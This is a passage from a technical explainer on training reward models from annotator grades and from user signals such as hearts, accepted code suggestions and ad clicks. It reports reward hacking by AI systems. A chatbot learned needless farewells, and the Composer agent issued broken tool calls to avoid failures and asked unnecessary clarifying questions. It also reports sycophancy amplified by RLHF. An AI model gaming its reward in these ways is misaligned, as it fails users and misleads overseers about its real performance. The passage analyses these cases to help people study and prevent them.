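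The same filter can erase a minority's strong preference. Suppose three annotators call script A slightly better and two call script B much better, because B works with their camera. The filter keeps the three closest grades, which are the mild votes for A, so the dataset records a unanimous "A is slightly better".

Such disagreements are common, and most aren't mistakes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual HelpSteer2 annotations, including those left out of the published dataset. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 24% of pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair, the figure was 39%. The researchers then read samples of the disagreements and recorded the causes, often more than one per pair. Length contributed to 44% of the HelpSteer2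 cases and 38% of the MultiPref cases, while errors in the responses contributed to 24% and 14%. Unclear prompts contributed to about a fifth of the cases in each dataset.

Reward models trained on merged labels score two responses almost as far apart when annotators are divided over which is better as when they agree. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on HelpSteer2, one such model scored the responses 1.57 rating points apart when annotators agreed, and 1.34 points apart when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Training the model on all the individual labels and having it predict a range of scores for each response made it better at recognising the divisive pairs.

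Filtering improves results on the usual test, RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons on which a reward model should score a known better answer higher. When Wang and colleagues put the pairs with widely spread annotations back into the training data, their reward model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7, and using every annotation lowered it to 92.3. But RewardBench counts one answer in each pair as right, so it can't measure what a minority loses when the filter removes its votes.

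### Biases that raters share

More annotators per response reduce random errors, but not biases that most annotators share. The best-known is a preference for longer answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes it as consistent but modest. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, found that people favoured the longer response when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when the difference was very large. Clear instructions seem to help. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between a response's length and its helpfulness rating was 0.08, down from 0.20 in the original HelpSteer, and annotators making the later comparisons were instructed to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. Even so, when Wang and colleagues trained a policy against their best reward model, the policy's answers became 27% longer.

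Length is a problem mainly when it hides a more serious flaw in the answer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that in comparisons of medical answers, the preferred answers were longer, and preference was associated with lower scores on safety-critical criteria. Correcting for length can also do harm, because some questions need a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two correction methods lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response.

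Position has a smaller effect. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference favoured the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. This may be a recency effect, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The separate ratings of the same responses show a similar gap, but annotators gave those in sequence too, so they can't show which explanation is right. Showing each pair in both orders to different people would distinguish the two. *Cheems* found no significant position preference among its human annotators, although GPT-4o tended to favour the later response.

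The bias with the most serious consequences is towards answers that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues measured it in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' preferences, for 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy. A logistic regression on these features predicted people's choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. No feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive.

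Users are often right, however, so agreeing with them is often the right response. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge how much each response validated the user and whether the user's claim was sound. They report the share of comparisons in which the preferred response validated the user more, minus the share in which it validated the user less.

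| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, raters show only a weak preference for validation when it would do harm. In Chatbot Arena, the preference is strongest in those cases, perhaps because voters on a public site pick whatever they personally like. Community Alignment, which used annotators recruited in five countries to study differences in values, shows almost no bias toward validation. The choice of raters and instructions therefore seems to matter more than any general human taste for flattery. These figures measure validation of the views in the user's message, which a hired rater may not share.

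Training can turn a small bias in the labels into a large one in the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that mild training increases agreement with false beliefs whenever agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 55% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.20, and the reference model agrees with false claims 20% of the time. If the responses differ in no other way, the ideal policy under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ agrees 65% of the time. The increase is small if the reference model almost never agrees with false claims. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreement just large enough to stop the rate of agreement from rising.

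Real training is less regular than this calculation. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 responses, two of their three measures of sycophancy fell, but two of the three rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

### Formulas for graded labels

Ratings have the simplest conversion, which is regression. The reward model outputs a number for each response, and training minimises the squared error

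$$\big(r(x,y) - \text{rating}\big)^2$$

In regression, the best prediction is the average rating, so a response that three people rate 5, 4 and 3 should score 4. The labels don't guarantee that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5, as regression assumes, but the scores have a fixed meaning. For example, HelpSteer2 stores its ratings as 0 to 4, so a developer can keep only the responses that score above 3. The best comparison-based model in the NVIDIA project produced scores between −33.5 and 2.65, which have no fixed meaning.

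Graded comparisons require a change to the Bradley-Terry loss, $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other. The developers of Llama 2 subtracted a margin $m$ that grows with the grade:

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$$

Wang and colleagues proposed multiplying the loss instead, with $m$ equal to 1, 2 or 3 for the three strengths of preference:

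$$-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

A soft-label loss replaces the certain win with a probability $p$, for instance 0.95 for the strongest grade:

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The table applies each loss to a pair that annotators graded "much better". In one case the reward model has the order right with a gap of 1, and in the other it has the order badly wrong. The push is the slope of the loss, as before.

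| Loss | Loss at gap 1 | Push at gap 1 | Loss at gap −3 | Push at gap −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.31 | 0.27 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| Margin, m = 3 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| Scaled, m = 3 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 9.15 | 2.86 |
| Soft label, p = 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 2.90 | 0.90 |

Wang and colleagues object that the margin loss is high even for pairs the model already orders correctly. At a gap of 1, though, its gradient is close in size to that of the scaled loss. The gradients differ more at a gap of 3, where the margin loss's is 0.50 and the scaled loss's is only 0.14, and for badly misordered pairs, where the scaled loss's is almost three times as large.

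Scaling has the same effect as entering a "much better" pair three times, and this changes what the score measures. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 users gain a little from A and 40 gain a lot from B, and the plain loss puts A ahead by 0.41. If the first group answers "slightly better" and the second "much better", the scaled loss weighs 60 votes against 120 and puts B ahead by 0.69. Grades can therefore restore some of the information about strength of preference that plain choices leave out, but only if the pipeline keeps both groups' labels. The factor of 3 is also the designer's guess at how much more a strong preference should count.

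The soft-label loss stops widening the gap at 2.94, where the model predicts a 95% chance of winning. In their work on ordinal feedback, Liu and colleagues define $p$ as the share of the population that would prefer the response. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would choose that response. Individual annotators can't know the true share, but their labels only have to be right on average. For example, if 80% of people prefer A, the labels average to the correct 0.8 when 60% of annotators answer "better", which counts as 1, and 40% answer "same", which counts as 0.5.

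How strongly people prefer an answer differs from how many people prefer it. Nearly everyone may agree that an answer with one typo fewer is slightly better, and a label of 0.75 would then be wrong. Still, the approach uses labels that other pipelines throw away. Liu and colleagues note that the Llama 3 team collected four strengths of preference, merged the top two and discarded the rest.

### Learning the thresholds from data

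In all these formulas for comparisons, the designer has to choose the numbers that go with each grade. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn them instead, using a standard statistical method called ordinal regression. The method assumes that an annotator perceives the score gap with some random error, and that a set of thresholds divides the possible gaps into intervals, one for each grade. The probability of a grade whose interval runs from $\zeta_{\text{low}}$ to $\zeta_{\text{high}}$ is

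$$P(\text{grade}) = \sigma(\zeta_{\text{high}} - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_{\text{low}} - \Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is now the score of A minus the score of B. Training adjusts the scores and the thresholds together to make the observed grades as probable as possible. Suppose the thresholds have settled at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 on either side of zero, and A's score is 1 higher than B's.

| Grade for A | Interval | Probability |
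|---|---|---|
| Much better | above 3 | 12% |
| Better | 1.5 to 3 | 26% |
| Slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 24% |
| About the same | −0.5 to 0.5 | 20% |
| Slightly worse | −1.5 to −0.5 | 11% |
| Worse | −3 to −1.5 | 6% |
| Much worse | below −3 | 2% |

If the annotator chose "much better", the loss is $-\log 0.12$, or 2.13. This equals the margin loss with a margin of 3 because the top grade has only a lower threshold, which acts as a learned margin. Middle grades such as "slightly better" also have an upper threshold, so training narrows the score gap when it is too wide. The three modified losses don't require an upper threshold for "slightly better", but they can't learn one either.

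If the model puts every training pair in the right interval, scaling up all scores and thresholds by the same factor always lowers the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add a penalty on large thresholds.

### How much the choice of formula matters

Wang and colleagues ran the first comparison of ratings and preferences on matched data, starting from Llama 3.1 70B each time.

| Training | RewardBench score |
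|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled | 92.7 |
| Scaled, starting from the regression model | 93.7 |

These gaps are small. Regression and the scaled loss differ by 0.3 points, or about 9 of the 2,985 comparisons if each counted equally, and the sampling error on a single score is about half a point. The researchers also used RewardBench to choose among several saved versions of each model, which favours whichever method had versions that scored higher by chance. The 1.2-point gap between the plain and scaled losses is more likely to be real, but the margin loss uses the same grades and gained nothing.

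The team raised the score to 93.7 by following regression with scaled training on separately collected comparisons. When they instead used pairs derived from the same ratings as the regression, the score was 92.9, no better than regression alone. The benefit of separate comparisons fits the finding that annotators often prefer one of two equally rated responses.

Ordinal regression has had mixed results. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on graded comparisons from HelpSteer2 and its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which is more than four times as large and includes code and other languages. The main ordinal method had the best average on RewardBench in three of the six combinations of model and dataset. With Llama on HelpSteer2, it scored 84.3 against 80.2 for the margin loss, but with Zephyr on the same data, it scored 76.8 against 80.7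 for soft labels. On RM-Bench, it came first in four of the six combinations.

It was better at predicting the grades themselves. On 448 held-out pairs, it came within one level of the annotators' grade 72.5% of the time. The best model trained with one of the other losses reached 48.7%, using thresholds fitted after training. The researchers also report that the average score gap on wrongly ordered pairs fell from 3.83 under plain Bradley-Terry to 0.50. Part of that drop may reflect a smaller scale of scores, since the penalty on thresholds also keeps the scores small. All the models trained for eight passes through the data instead of the usual one, so those with the older losses may have overfitted.

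Another approach applies the levels to single responses. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the reward model outputs a probability for every rating level, and training raises the probability that the chosen response's rating exceeds the rejected one's. If half the raters love a response and half dislike it, the predicted distribution can have two peaks, where regression would give only an average. Training can also use rough labels of good, normal and bad. Adding them changed the average over four benchmarks by less than a point at every model size, so their main use is to give the scores an absolute meaning.

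### Training on ratings and comparisons together

Instead of running one kind of training after the other, a designer can run both at once. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, attach two output layers to the same network. One layer gives a single score and learns from comparisons. The other predicts ratings for attributes such as correctness and verbosity. The training loss is the sum

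$$-\log\sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big) + \sum_k \big(\hat{a}_k - a_k\big)^2$$

where $a_k$ is the annotators' rating on attribute $k$ and $\hat{a}_k$ is the prediction. The two terms can use different prompts and responses, so a large set of cheap comparisons can go with a small set of careful ratings.

A network trained only on comparisons can use any feature that correlates with winning, including length. Training it to also predict correctness and verbosity separately should force its internal representation to distinguish the two, which should improve the single score even when the reward doesn't use the attribute predictions. With a 2-billion-parameter model, 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2's ratings, joint training raised the RewardBench average from 64.2 to 71.0 for the single score and from 55.8 to 65.4 for the attribute predictions.

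Joint training also resisted reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward in ways the designers did not want. When the researchers trained a policy with PPO against an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the reward kept rising, but the score from a separate, more reliable judge rose slowly and then fell. Against the jointly trained model, the judge's score rose throughout. The advantage held when prompts came from a different source than the reward model's training data. But the judge was a 7-billion-parameter reward model also trained on preference data, so it could share weaknesses with the models it judged. With a stronger base model and unfamiliar prompts, the ordinary reward model showed no clear hacking either.

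### Learning from single good or bad labels

Some feedback only labels a single response as good or bad. A classifier like the one Sun and colleagues trained can turn these labels into rewards. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead trains the policy directly on the labels without a reward model, as DPO does with pairs. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

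Let $h$ be the logarithm of the response's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. KTO compares $h$ with a reference point $z$, an estimate of the average of the same quantity over the policy's own responses. The losses are

$$\text{good: } \lambda_G\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(h - z))\big] \qquad \text{bad: } \lambda_B\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z - h))\big]$$

so training makes good responses more likely than the reference point and bad ones less likely. The weights $\lambda_G$ and $\lambda_B$ correct for lopsided data. With 9,000 good labels and 1,000 bad ones, giving the bad labels nine times the weight makes the two sides count equally.

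The push is strongest when $h$ is near $z$ and weakens as $h$ moves away in either direction. If $\beta(h - z)$ is −4 for a response labelled good, the push is only 7% of its maximum. DPO, by contrast, pushes hardest on the pairs that the policy has most wrong. The weak push at the extremes protects KTO against mislabelled examples, but the policy also learns little from correct labels on the responses it finds hardest.

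KTO suits feedback that arrives one response at a time, such as reactions from a product's users, especially when one verdict is much more common than the other. It suits careful grades less well, because converting ratings from 1 to 5 into good and bad requires a cut-off, after which a 4 and a 5 may count the same. Single verdicts also mix the quality of the answer with the difficulty of the request, which comparisons avoid by holding the prompt constant. If users mark every answer to an impossible question as bad, KTO lowers the probability of the honest answers along with the rest.

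## Turning user behaviour and real-world outcomes into rewards

Unlike hired raters, people who use a product need the answers they get, and what they do next is evidence of how good those answers were. They might press a heart button, accept a code suggestion, keep an edit, click an advertisement or come back the following week. These signals cost little to collect. But people press a heart button for many reasons, and a reward based on hearts trains the model to get them for any of those reasons.

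A careful designer chooses a signal, fits a model that predicts it from the conversation and the response, checks the predictions against live tests, and only then decides whether to train on them. That decision needs separate evidence that responses that attract more of the signal are also better, because a reward works only if this is true, and a model can predict the signal using anything that tends to accompany it. A predictor that would make a bad reward can still help to block a bad release or choose among candidate responses.

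### Choosing a signal

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a model to attract these reactions. They wanted a signal that was common enough to supply data, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction.

To check the last of these, they looked at users' first day with the chatbot and whether the same users were still active 8 to 14 days later. When the share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. If 40% of users normally stay, 8% higher odds means 41.9% stay.

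This is a correlation, and people who enjoy chatbots may be more likely both to press hearts and to come back. The analysis controlled for how much each person used the chatbot on the first day, which only partly rules out this explanation. The expected gain in retention is also small for any increase in hearts that training could achieve. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart. If the analysis measured hearts as a share of messages, even the largest increase the team later produced, to 0.128%, would correspond to a rise of about 0.02% in the odds of staying.

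Retention itself is closer to what the company wants, but it responds very weakly to changes in a model. *SERM* (2026) reports that, in a live test, an improved search-relevance model reduced negative feedback by 1.2% but raised 14-day retention by only 0.036%. Detecting such a small change takes a huge number of users, and retention doesn't show which responses brought people back.

### Fitting a model to rare reactions

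Han and colleagues built a dataset of a million responses, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. They included far more responses with hearts than chance would supply, raising their share from 0.1% to 10%. They then trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to output the probability $p$ of a heart, using the standard loss for yes-or-no labels:

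$$-\big[s \log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\big]$$

where $s$ is the label. Without the extra positive examples, almost every training step would have gone on responses that nobody reacted to.

But the predicted probabilities are then far too high. The odds of a heart are 1 to 999 in real traffic and 1 to 9 in the training data. If the team sampled each group at random, the predicted odds are all 999/9 = 111 times too high, and dividing them by 111 corrects them.

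| Predicted probability | Predicted odds | Corrected odds | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 111 | 0.9% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 9 to 111 | 7.5% |

The correction doesn't change the order of responses, so it doesn't affect a system that picks the best of several. It also has no effect in GRPO if the reward is the log-odds, $\log[p/(1-p)]$, because it then subtracts 4.71 from every score, and GRPO cancels this constant when it subtracts the group average. *RLBFF* (2025), which trains a reward model to answer yes or no, uses a log-odds reward and makes the same point about constant biases.

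The correction does matter if the reward is the probability itself, because it changes the relative gaps between responses. Predictions of 10%, 50% and 90% are evenly spaced, so GRPO neither encourages nor discourages the middle response. After correction, that response falls well below the group's average and GRPO discourages it. A designer also needs corrected probabilities to compare predictions with live rates, apply a fixed cut-off, or add up signals that were upsampled by different amounts.

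Each label also comes from a different conversation, so the training data never includes a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. To measure the effect, Han and colleagues took a public set of preference pairs, removed one response from each pair, and labelled the remaining ones good or bad. A classifier trained on these single labels was about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full pairs, and the gap narrowed with more data. This is encouraging, but the labels came from raters comparing two answers, and live reactions depend much more on what the conversation was about.

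### What a missing reaction means

Labelling every response without a heart as 0 treats a missing heart as dislike. When 999 messages in 1,000 get no heart, most satisfied users must be among those who didn't give one.

In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues analyse this problem using the example of copying a response. They assume that users copy only responses that satisfy them, so

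$$P(\text{copy}) = P(\text{satisfied}) \times P(\text{acts})$$

where the second factor is how readily that kind of response prompts people to act. Suppose factual answers satisfy 60% of users, half of whom copy the text, while casual chat satisfies 90%, of whom 5% copy it. Users then copy 30% of the factual answers and 4.5% of the chat. A model that counts uncopied responses as bad would rate the factual answers far higher, although the chat satisfied more people. Among the uncopied responses, 43% of the factual answers and 90% of the chat were satisfactory.

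The proposed method, ImplicitRM, trains two estimators together, one for satisfaction $s$ and one for the tendency to act $a$. For each uncopied response, it computes the chance that the user was satisfied but silent, which is roughly

$$\frac{s(1-a)}{1-sa}$$

and trains the satisfaction estimator towards that value instead of 0. The researchers simulated silent users by hiding labels in three public datasets. The share of variation in the true labels that the reward model explained rose from 12% to 31% on HelpSteer, from 15% to 52% on UltraFeedback and from 55% to 79% on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with treating silence as dislike.

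Real logs are harder to interpret because they show only the product of users' satisfaction and their tendency to act on it. A copying rate of 4.5% could come from either 90% satisfaction and a 5% tendency to act, or 5% satisfaction and a 90% tendency to act. The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that the method correctly estimates which users were satisfied but did not act. In practice, a designer would want outside evidence, for instance from asking a random sample of users whether the answer helped.

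### From prediction to training

Han and colleagues next checked whether their love model could predict the effect of a new chatbot. They had it score the responses of ten earlier versions, none trained directly on love reactions, to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the love rate that Meta had measured in live tests. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even a correlation of 0.80 would make the score useful for stopping a release that users would like less. The researchers caution that other signals, especially slow ones such as retention, can be much harder to predict.

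However, the test doesn't cover what happens in training, because none of the ten versions had been optimised to raise the score. Training on the score pushes a policy towards whatever raises it, including behaviour that was rare in these versions.

The love model itself showed warning signs. Given one loved response and one that wasn't, it scored the loved one higher 85% of the time, but it was poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes gave correct refusals low scores. Many of its highest-scoring responses were warm farewells.

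The team trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward. They differed in the weight on the love reward, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts. Meta then assigned users at random to the three versions.

| Weight on love | Love reactions in the live test | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses containing "bye" |
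|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.1% of responses | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | up 9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | up 28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

These gains raise the number of hearts per million prompts from about 1,000 to 1,097 and 1,280. The confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, but that calculation treats every prompt as independent. Meta assigned whole users to each version, and a few users may account for many of the hearts. The smaller gain could therefore be due to chance, which is a much less likely explanation for the larger one.

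Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentage changes in this score aren't meaningful because it comes from a Bradley-Terry model, where the zero point is arbitrary. The score drops of 0.07 and 0.25 correspond to raters choosing the original version's answers about 52% and 56% of the time.

Most of the change was in tone. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The two love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight began closing conversations for no reason, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". For example, when a user sent two gibberish messages, it replied to each by saying goodbye.

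The cause was in the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation that went well. The love model learned this correlation, so training on its scores rewarded farewells. Han and colleagues suggest counting the love score only when the helpfulness score is also high, which should still allow a goodbye where the user expects one.

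### Signals that Meta kept out of reinforcement learning

Another Meta team was more cautious. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict user signals, including a thumbs-up, a heart, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. The predictors for thumbs-up and continuing were the most reliable. They generally ranked versions the same way as the team's main reward model, which learned from trained annotators' comparisons. The team still decided not to use these predictors directly as rewards in reinforcement learning, because of four biases.

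- **Delayed feedback.** Users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question. They give it to the concrete answer that comes later, so the predictor favours long answers over asking what the user meant.
- **Ending bias.** Thumbs-ups cluster at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common. Nie and colleagues link this to the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o.
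- **Differing base rates.** The ratio of positive to negative labels varies between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. The predictor can therefore do well by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the response at all.
- **Confounding context.** A user who was already happy is more likely to react well to the next message. The predictor learns to read the mood of earlier turns rather than the quality of the latest one.

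Comparing several responses to the same prompt partly removes the last two biases, because the responses share a topic and history. The model still has an incentive to imitate the kinds of conversation that get more thumbs-ups. The comparison also doesn't reduce the other two biases, because a clarifying question and a long answer can both be responses to the same prompt.

The team instead used the predictors as extra scores in rejection sampling, where a model writes several candidate responses and the next version learns to imitate the best one. This limits how far the policy can change to raise its score. The team had reason to want such a limit after version 12, which was trained too hard on its reward and lost engagement. The love experiment was similar in that Han and colleagues also picked the best of four responses, but they repeated this for around 10,000 steps and gave the love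 score its own set of prompts.

The team still used live tests to decide whether each version was an improvement. Seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement, and the largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users chatted with them. But engagement was also the team's goal, and neither the tests nor the signals measure whether people were better off for chatting more.

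### Accepted suggestions and edits that last

Programmers have a practical reason to reject bad code from a model, since they have to work with the code they accept. Their behaviour is therefore a better guide to quality than a heart reaction to a chat message.

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how it learned when to stay quiet. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

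$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is $p - 0.25$, where $p$ is the chance that the user accepts it. This is positive when $p$ is above 25%, so the best policy shows a suggestion only then. At a 40% chance of acceptance the expected reward is 0.15, and at 10% it is −0.15. The designer chooses the cut-off, and the model learns to estimate the chance of acceptance without a separate predictor.

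The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before but were interrupted less often. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, programmers went from accepting 30 suggestions and rejecting 70 to accepting about 30 and rejecting 49.

An acceptance rate can mislead on its own, because showing fewer suggestions raises it. GitHub reported in November 2025 that a new model for its rival feature had raised acceptance by 26.5% while showing 24.5% fewer suggestions. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about 4.5% fewer suggestions overall. But they also hid suggestions 25.6% less often, so the new model may still have been better.

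GitHub uses these acceptance and hiding rates to decide which model to release, but doesn't train on them. Over one summer the team tested nearly thirty candidates and released none. The training reward comes from a large language model that grades each suggested edit against written criteria, which the team revises whenever it finds new kinds of unhelpful edit. Because the live signals are kept out of training, the policy has had no chance to learn how to exploit them, so they remain a fairly independent test.

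When a programmer rejects a suggestion and writes different code, the replacement shows what would have been right, which the rejection alone does not. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Tencent that learns from these corrections. When it makes a suggestion, the system records the code just before and just after the cursor. It waits until the programmer moves on, then takes whatever code now stands between the two. A language model trims this to the piece the programmer needed, and the result becomes a training example to imitate. Acceptance of suggestions rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. This method avoids having to design a reward, but it relies on the programmer's final code being good. It also needs a product in which users correct the output, which few people do with a chatbot's advice.

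### Training on live users every five hours

Cursor has gone furthest in training directly on live behaviour. Its coding agent, Composer, reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a training loop that can release a new version every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, runs tests to catch regressions, and releases the result.

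Speed matters because the update rule assumes that the responses came from the model being updated. Old responses show which actions worked for an earlier model, and training on them makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Nie and colleagues found a similar effect at Meta. Engagement per active user was 10.6% higher when they trained on conversations with the latest version of the model rather than with older ones.

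In a live test of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures. The agent also responded 10.3% faster, which might account for some of the drop in dissatisfaction.

Composer also learned two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. The first was to issue broken tool calls. A tool call is a formatted request to read a file or run a command, and Cursor had been discarding every example in which the call was invalid. Composer could therefore avoid a negative reward on a task it was likely to fail by making a broken call. Broken calls can become more common even though discarded examples have no direct effect on training, because each failed attempt lowers the probability of making a real attempt, and the probabilities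 must sum to 1. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

In the other, subtler exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Suppose the reward is 1 for an edit that lasts, −1 for one that the user removes, and 0 for a question. An edit with a 40% chance of lasting then has an expected reward of −0.2, so asking a question is the better choice even when the request is clear. The rate of editing fell steeply until the team noticed the drop in their monitoring and changed the reward.

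A reward of 0 for doing nothing taught Tab to stay quiet, which was useful because the programmer hadn't asked for anything. Composer's users had asked for something, and the same reward encouraged unnecessary clarifying questions. Meta's thumbs-up signal had the opposite fault and discouraged necessary ones. Composer's and Meta's rewards each scored only one kind of response properly, and how readily the policy asked questions depended on how the designers had scored the other kind.

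Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, whereas real users who are trying to finish a task notice when it isn't finished, so each exploit in effect becomes a bug report. This argument is reasonable for code, where people depend on the result, but weaker where the exploit pleases users, as when Meta's users gave more hearts to the version that kept saying goodbye. Even with code, a user can keep an edit for months before finding the bug in it. Cursor discovered the needless questions by monitoring the editing rate, not through a fall in the reward.

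### Clicks and sales

Businesses often have a metric they already want to raise. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a model on one such metric, the share of people who click on an ad after seeing it. The model, AdLlama, rewrites an advertiser's text and offers several versions to choose from.

Clicks depend on the picture, the product and the audience as well as the words. Facebook had long let advertisers submit several texts for one advertisement, and the researchers used these to build about 7 million preference pairs in which only the text differed. They treated the text with the higher click rate as preferred and trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on the pairs. This worked better for telling similar texts apart than predicting each text's click rate directly. But if Facebook's delivery system showed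 two texts to different sorts of people, some of the difference in clicks was due to the audience.

The reward model picked the text labelled better in only 57% of new pairs. This is better than it sounds, because the labels are noisy. The researchers required at least 2,000 views per text. If two texts have true click rates of 3.0% and 3.2% and each gets 2,000 views, the better text gets the higher measured rate only about 64% of the time. Even a perfect judge of such pairs would therefore seem to be wrong in more than a third of them.

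A weak reward model can still be useful if training doesn't rely on it too heavily. The team trained the policy with PPO, subtracting a KL penalty and a length penalty from the reward. The reward rose reliably, but after a certain number of steps the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers chose a version from before this point using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements.

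They then ran a ten-week live test with 34,849 advertisers. Half got AdLlama, and the other half got a model trained only to imitate good examples. The click rate was 6.7% higher for advertisers with AdLlama, at roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. If the two models performed equally well, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements, which suggests that they liked the texts.

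Advertisers want sales, but sales were too rare to train on, so clicks stood in for them. If 2% of clicks led to a purchase, a text with 2,000 views and a 3% click rate would produce about one sale, which is too few to rank two texts by. But training on clicks can reward exaggerated texts, which attract visitors who are then disappointed and don't buy. The published results cover only clicks, so they don't show how much the gain increased sales.

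### Checked task success

The cleanest outcome signal comes from a program that tests whether the task was done. To check the photo-renaming script, a designer could run it on a folder of pictures whose dates are known and give a reward of 1 if every file gets the right name and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on the user's mood, whether they reacted, or how friendly the explanation was.

A program can also check every response in a group, whereas a live user normally sees only one, which leaves the others without a signal unless a reward model predicts it. Running 64 scripts for the same request on the test folder gives 64 results that differ only because the scripts do. This avoids the differences in base rates and earlier turns that made Meta's signals hard to use.

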